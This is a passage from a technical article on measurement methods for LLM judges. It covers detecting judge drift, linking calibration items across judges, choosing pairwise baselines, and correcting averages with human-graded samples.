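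A separate monitor tracks whether scores on live work are falling. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the system under test has probably become worse, but if the calibration items raise one, the judge has probably changed. Because a harsher judge also lowers the live scores and may set off the live alarm first, Li waits for a set number of further items before attributing the drop to the system.

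To test the method, Li simulated streams of 1,200 items in which the judge changed a quarter of the way through. In one test, the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method correctly attributed the change in scores to the judge in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries, typically after about 500 items. It never attributed the change to the system being scored, partly because the live monitor responds only to falling scores.

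The harder test used the same model with a stricter prompt. With chatbot answers, the method wrongly identified the system alone as the cause in 29 of 120 runs when it waited for 50 items, and in 10 when it waited for 300. With summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered the scores more, the figures were 5 and 0.

In half of these runs, the system had also become worse, but Li's method is designed to report only the change in the judge. The company then has to recalibrate the judge before it can assess the system.

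The judge also has to regrade calibration items often enough. In the tests above, Li used 200 calibration items and had the judge regrade one for every five live items. In another test with a simulated harsher judge, Li used 50 calibration items and had the judge regrade one for every 20 live items. The method wrongly attributed the change in scores to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

The method tracks average gaps, so it may miss some changes. Gemma 4 was stricter with weak work and more lenient with strong work, and such shifts can largely cancel out in an average. Li also pools all topics, which makes it harder to notice a judge that has changed only on questions about code.

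### When the graded models improve

A judge that stays the same may still become less accurate as the models it grades improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained nine judges to pick the correct answer from a pair of answers to difficult mathematics problems. The training answers came from weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems. All nine judges were less accurate on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%.

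Answers from stronger models may be harder to judge, but a judge's familiarity with the type of answer also seems to matter. Training on the stronger models' answers improved every judge's accuracy on the same test, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Eight of the nine judges trained this way then did worse on answers from weaker models than on those from stronger ones.

The judges trained on newer answers were still about as accurate on old answers as the original judges. The study used fairly small judges that chose between two answers, so it doesn't show how a large judge's severity would change. But it gives a reason to include recent answers in the calibration set.

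Better models can also produce answers that all beat the best calibration item. The recode $C$ then puts every new answer in the top category and can't measure further progress. The straight-line formula still returns a number, but that number depends on the assumption that the line continues beyond the best item.

For example, suppose a judge gives a 4 to an item at level 0 and an 8 to one at level 1, but its grades bunch together near the top, so it gives a 9 to an answer at level 2. The formula places that answer at

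$$\frac{9 - 4}{8 - 4} = 1.25$$

Three-quarters of the improvement beyond the best calibration item has disappeared. Adding a calibration item at level 2 would reveal this loss. But if the judge already gives the level 1 item 10 out of 10, better items can't help. The developer would then need a more demanding rubric or a longer scale, and either change creates a new judge.

Benchmarks with fixed questions have the same problem. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a set of questions whose difficulty the researchers estimated using a panel of existing models. If a new model's ability is outside the panel's range, the set may have too few questions near the model's level to estimate its ability precisely. In that case, the researchers generate questions at about that level and place them on the existing scale.

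### Adding new calibration items

New calibration items have to go on the same scale as the old ones. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, does this for benchmarks with fixed-parameter calibration. The researchers first use a group of reference models to estimate the parameters of the questions in some initial datasets. When they add a dataset, they estimate parameters only for the new questions and keep the earlier estimates unchanged.

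The same idea works for judges. We use the old calibration items to estimate the current judge's offset and slope, then convert its grades for the new items into levels. In this invented example, items A and B are the original calibration items, and a different judge is in use each year:

| Item | Level | Grade from 2026 judge | Grade from 2027 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | |
| B | 1 | 7 | 5 |
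| C, added in 2026 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 7 |
| D, added in 2027 | 1.75 | | 8 |

In 2026, one level is worth three points, so C's level is (8.5 − 4)/3 = 1.5. In 2027, the half level between B and C is worth two points. D scores three points above B, so its level is 1 + 0.5 × 3/2 = 1.75.

Holding the old levels fixed keeps published scores from changing whenever someone adds an item, but it also preserves mistakes. Suppose C deserved an 8 from the 2026 judge but got an 8.5 by chance. C's true level is then 1.33, so D's level should be 1.5. It is recorded as 1.75 instead, even though the 2027 judge made no error.

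A real link should therefore use many items, preferably graded by several judges. If the new items come from a recent model and the only judge is from the same model family, any self-preference will bias the scale.

The choice of fixed points also affects the results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of model ability. It fixes the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The estimates varied somewhat with the choice of this benchmark, and they also depended on which benchmarks the analysis included.

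### How linking errors add up

A long comparison may need many links, one for each new judge or set of items. If each link has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variances add, and after $k$ links the total error has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \dots + \sigma^2} = \sigma\sqrt{k}$$

Sunkavalli simulated only one link, with an error of 6.6 points. Purely as an illustration, this table shows what would happen if every later link had an independent error of the same size:

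| Links | Standard deviation of the error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | ±13 |
| 4 | 13.2 | ±26 |
| 9 | 19.8 | ±39 |
| 16 | 26.4 | ±52 |

After nine links, the typical error is about as large as the change from Opus 4.5 to 4.6. Using 400 calibration essays instead of 100 would halve every figure in the table.

The errors are independent only if each link uses different essays. If every judge grades the same essays, the intermediate judges cancel:

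$$(\bar g_2 - \bar g_1) + (\bar g_3 - \bar g_2) = \bar g_3 - \bar g_1$$

The chain then gives the same answer as comparing the first and last judges directly, and its error doesn't grow just because of the judges in between. This is a good reason to keep some of the original items as long as judges can still distinguish between them, even after adding harder ones.

Errors in the same direction add up faster than random ones. If every link makes the newer models look 3 points better than they are, the total bias after nine links is 27 points, and using more essays of the same kind won't reduce it. This could happen if each new judge favors the writing style of its own generation.

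An old judge with downloadable weights can provide a useful check. No provider can withdraw it, so it can grade the newest items directly, without relying on the chain. The check is less useful if the new work is too good for the old judge to assess.

Fresh human scores can also reveal accumulated errors. Li recommends relabeling calibration items periodically because people's interpretation of a criterion can change. But if the new graders are stricter than the old ones, relabeling would also shift the scale. Having the new graders score some of the original items as well, without seeing the earlier scores, would measure this difference.

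## When do other methods work better?

Calibration items are most useful when different judges have graded different work and nobody can bring all of it together. In other situations, one of these four methods may be simpler or more accurate:

| Method | What it makes comparable | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Regrading everything with one judge | Individual scores and averages, on that judge's scale | Access to all the work |
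| Pairwise comparison | The order of answers | Answers to the same prompts |
| Scored examples in the prompt | Individual scores, if judges follow the examples | A few scored items |
| Human grades for a random sample | Averages, on the human scale | Human graders for every group of work |

### Regrading with one judge

As with a change of judge version, regrading everything costs little and removes differences between judges, but it requires access to all the work.

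The judge's own errors also remain. They cancel in a comparison between two models only if the judge treats both models' answers alike. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from either. It also accepts 70% of model A's wrong answers but only 30% of model B's, perhaps because A's mistakes are more plausible. The judge then reports these accuracies:

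$$\text{A: } 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 82\% \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 66\%$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found real differences of this kind. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows the share of correct answers each judge accepted plus the share of wrong answers it rejected, minus 1. A perfect judge would score 1, and one that guesses would score about 0. The invented judge above would score 0.2 on model A's answers and 0.6 on model B's.

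| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The math differences could be due to chance, but the biology ones are too large for that. Even in math, Mistral Large's verdicts put the two models 4.6 percentage points apart when their true accuracies differed by only 0.3.

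Averaging several judges removes only the errors they don't share. Mukherjee and colleagues compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. They measured how well averages of one to five judges matched the average of two of the raters, and did the same for the remaining rater. They report the results as angles, which correspond to roughly these correlations:

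| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | One human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the task's requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Natural, grammatical language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| No unsupported content | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

On the first criterion, which raters can verify, the average of five judges did better than one person. On the other two, the average would never quite match one person, however many similar judges were added, although the gap is small for unsupported content.

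Because providers can change a model without notice, it's also best to grade old and new work in the same run, in random order.

### Pairwise comparison

A judge that compares two answers directly doesn't need a scale, so it doesn't matter how harshly it scores or how narrow a range of scores it uses. Judges can still pick different winners if they weight accuracy and style differently. Direct comparison also introduces a new error, since the judge may favor an answer because it was shown first or second.

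Züfle and colleagues tested this on recorded conversations between strangers. They paired each of 91 highly successful conversations with each of 35 unsuccessful ones and showed every pair in both orders. The table shows how often each judge identified the better conversation, using its best prompt:

| Judge | Scoring each conversation separately | Comparing the two directly |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal (audio) | 93.6% | 50.0% |
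| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (transcripts) | 94.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B (transcripts) | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (transcripts) | 90.3% | 91.0% |

Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 picked the first of two conversations about 90% of the time. A judge that picks the first one in both orders is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy is 50%. Judging each pair in both orders keeps this bias from helping either side, but it doubles the number of judgments and can't reveal which conversation the judge prefers if it picks the first one both times. The conversations were also long, at 25 minutes or more, and two together exceeded the context window of many models (the amount of input they can take at once).

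The judges were fairly small, and the one that did best at direct comparison showed no such collapse. But its advantage over separate scoring was under one percentage point.

The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of models. $M$ models form $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so comparing every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts takes 173,250 comparisons. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two popular benchmarks, instead compare every model with a single baseline, which would take about 16,500 comparisons in this example.

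### A baseline answer is also a calibration item

A baseline answer works like a single anchoring vignette. The judge rates each new answer as worse than, equal to or better than the baseline, and these ratings match the three values the recode $C$ can take with one vignette. A baseline therefore has some of the same weaknesses. If nearly every answer is worse than the baseline, the comparisons do little to distinguish the answers, just as comparing people with a marathon runner does little to distinguish most people's health.

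*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of baseline affects rankings. It used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with one made from all possible pairs, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge throughout. With the best baseline, Gemma 3 27B, Kendall's tau was .957, which means that about 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order. With the worst, OpenAI's o3, it was .818, or about 21 pairs.

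OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When o3 was the baseline, those prompts couldn't help rank the other models. Very weak baselines lost too often to separate the other models, and mid-strength models generally made the best baselines.

The choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the rankings with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Switching from the worst baseline to the best raised tau, the measure of agreement, by .18 to .31, depending on the judge. Switching from the worst of five judges to the best, with all pairs compared, raised it by .18.

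A poor baseline also increases the number of prompts needed. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results against the baseline differ. Detecting this reliably takes about 617 such prompts. With the most informative baseline, results for a typical pair of models differed on 61% of prompts, so the benchmark would need about 1,012 prompts in total. With o3 as the baseline, they differed on 45%, so it would need about 1,372. Both totals exceed the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard.

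The best baseline is close in ability to the models under comparison, so it has to change as models improve, which makes long-term trends difficult to follow. A 60% win rate against last year's baseline and a 45% win rate against this year's can't be compared without linking the two baselines, which introduces its own error. Win rates from two judges also aren't comparable if one judge finds the baseline answers better than the other does, for instance because they come from its own model family. This is a failure of vignette equivalence, and removing the numerical scale doesn't prevent it.

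Ranking models through a baseline also assumes that if A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, then A beats B. LLM judges sometimes violate this assumption on individual prompts, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect it to hold well enough on average. With three models or fewer, they recommend comparing every pair, which requires no more comparisons than using an outside baseline. With more models, they suggest testing candidate baselines on a small sample first. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines.

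### Scored examples in the prompt

Scored examples in the prompt could help with problems that no rescaling can fix, such as a judge that overlooks a criterion.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested the idea on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a question counted as correct only if the right answer had the highest score with no tie. In some conditions, the prompt also contained an answer to a different question, with a score:

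| Prompt | Graded once | Average of eight gradings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With a good answer as the example | 72.4% | |
| With a bad answer as the example | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| With a one-sentence criterion instead | 74.7% | 83.6% |

Adding an example to the judge's prompt gained one or two percentage points when the judge graded once and almost nothing when it graded eight times. An example from another category, such as a safety question in a math prompt, worked as well as a good answer from the same category. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from reducing noise, which averaging also does. A sentence telling the judge what to focus on helped more and cost less.

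This is weak evidence about comparability, though. The test measures only whether one judge ranks the right answer first, so a constant shift in all its scores would not change the result. GPT-5.4 also scored the examples itself, so they couldn't calibrate it to a human standard.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared two uses of human-rated examples on 405 answers to medical questions in three Indian languages. They used a fine-tuned version of Sarvam-M, an Indian model with 24 billion parameters. The first use was to fit a straight-line correction for each of four criteria. The second was to put two or three rated examples in the prompt of a trained version of the model.

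| Method | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.136 |
| Correction from 10 items | 0.063 |
| Correction from 40 items | 0.112 |
| Correction from 160 items | 0.144 |
| Two or three examples in the prompt | 0.178–0.184 |

With fewer than about 40 items, the results of the correction were so unstable that their 95% interval included zero. A line with a positive slope can't change the correlation on a single criterion, but a line fitted to a few noisy items may have a negative slope, which reverses the judge's ranking. If the true correlation is 0.13, this happens with a least-squares line about a third of the time with 10 items and a fifth of the time with 40. Combining four criteria with separately fitted lines can also change the overall correlation.

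So 40 isn't a general minimum. An offset has no slope to get wrong, and on the ENEM essays ten items were nearly enough.

The examples helped even without training. Adding them to the untrained Sarvam-M raised its correlation from 0.106 to 0.184, the same as the best trained version. The gain was smaller for Gemma 3 (0.124 to 0.166) and negligible for Aya Expanse (0.011 to 0.019). Examples also widened the three models' range of scores, from 32% to 62% of the human spread on average. Even so, a correlation of 0.184 leaves about 97% of the variation in human scores unexplained.

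Neither study tested whether examples bring different judges to the same level of severity. They may not, because the experiments with earlier scores in the prompt showed that judges can react differently to the same prompt. Examples also make every call longer, and in Lail and Markham's test with eight gradings they raised the cost by about 12%. Calibration items can still correct the differences that remain.

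### Correcting an average with human grades

If the goal is an average, such as a model's mean score this month, people can grade a random sample of the live work. The estimate is the judge's average over all the work plus the average difference between human and judge in the sample:

$$\hat\mu = \bar g_{\text{all}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(h_i - g_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers in the sample, and $h_i$ and $g_i$ are the human's and the judge's grades for answer $i$. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. For example, suppose a judge gives 1,000 answers an average of 7.4, and a person grades five of them:

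| Answer | Judge | Human | Human minus judge | Judge minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | −2 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | −2 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 7.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 | 6.0 |

The estimate is 7.4 − 1.0 = 6.4. This is higher than the human average of 6.0 because the judge's grades suggest the five answers were slightly weaker than the rest.

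Subtracting one point makes the average match the human one, but it doesn't correct individual grades. In the last column, four of the five grades are still wrong by a point. Two are too high and two are too low, so the errors cancel in the average.

The arithmetic is the same as for an offset from calibration items, but we draw the items at random from the work whose average we want. The method therefore doesn't need vignette equivalence, because no comparison depends on judges seeing the same quality in a separate set of items. Response consistency isn't a problem either, since the sample is live work. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased and that grading more work with the judge makes it more precise without adding bias.

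The answers people grade need to be chosen at random. If people grade only answers that users complained about, the judge's average error on those answers may be very different from its error on the rest. The sample also can't be tiny. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels in its software, citing evidence that the correction can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels.

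### How much does the judge add?

The basic estimate can be less precise than the human average if the judge is poor. A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge's grades a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu = \bar h + \lambda(\bar g_{\text{all}} - \bar g_{\text{sample}})$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the basic estimate, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is the human average. In the example, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 6.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 6.2. With the best weight and a very large number of judge grades, the variance is $1 - r^2$ times that of the human average, where $r$ is the correlation between judge and human. A sample of 100 human grades is then as informative as this many human grades without a judge:

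| Correlation between judge and human | Equivalent number of human grades |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

An LLM judge saves a lot of human work only when its scores agree closely with human grades. When the correlation between them is near 0.5, as on the ENEM essays, most of the information still comes from the human grades.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted the votes. The researchers used a random 10% of the human votes to correct the estimated win rates, and repeated this 1,000 times. A correct 90% interval should contain the true win rate in about 900 of those runs. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected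 interval never contained it. The tuned estimate's intervals contained it about as often as they should.

But those intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, too wide to show which of two similar models people preferred. Intervals from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. The correction made the judges' results trustworthy, but the judges seem to have added little to the human votes.

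Similar reasoning applies when an average has to meet a standard. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, consider a company that wants to show that a model's failure rate is below a limit. Their method uses a small human-graded set to estimate how often the judge catches real failures and how often it flags good answers by mistake, and allows for the uncertainty in both estimates. Applying their formula to a limit of 25%, with 100 human grades, 10,000 judge grades and a judge that catches 90% of failures, gives these results:

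| Evidence | Highest estimated failure rate that passes |
|---|---|
| Human grades only | 17.9% |
| Judge that wrongly flags 20% of good answers | 16.1% |
| Judge that wrongly flags 5% of good answers | 20.3% |
| Judge that wrongly flags 20%, if its error rates were known exactly | 23.9% |

A higher figure is better for the company because a safe model is then less likely to fail the test. Using the judge in the second row makes the test harder to pass than using human grades alone, even though the judge adds 10,000 grades. The last row shows that the main problem is estimating the judge's error rates from only 100 items. Feng and colleagues found that variants of prediction-powered inference generally had more statistical power than their own method. They recommend their method for showing how the judge goes wrong.

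### Every group needs its own sample

In the biology test described earlier, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found that sharing a correction between the two models could make the better model look worse, with an interval that seemed to rule out the correct ranking. In simulations where the judge was much better at grading one model than the other, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

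A company that compares ten models therefore needs ten random samples, and it needs new ones when the models or the judge change. Separate averages for topics or languages also need their own samples. With 100 human grades per group, ten models and five topics would take 5,000 grades. For many small groups, calibration items that every judge grades may be the only affordable choice, even though they rely on stronger assumptions.

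Two laboratories can use human-graded samples to compare averages without sharing a judge or any live work, provided their graders apply the same standard. Shared calibration items can help check this too, with the human graders scoring them instead of LLM judges.
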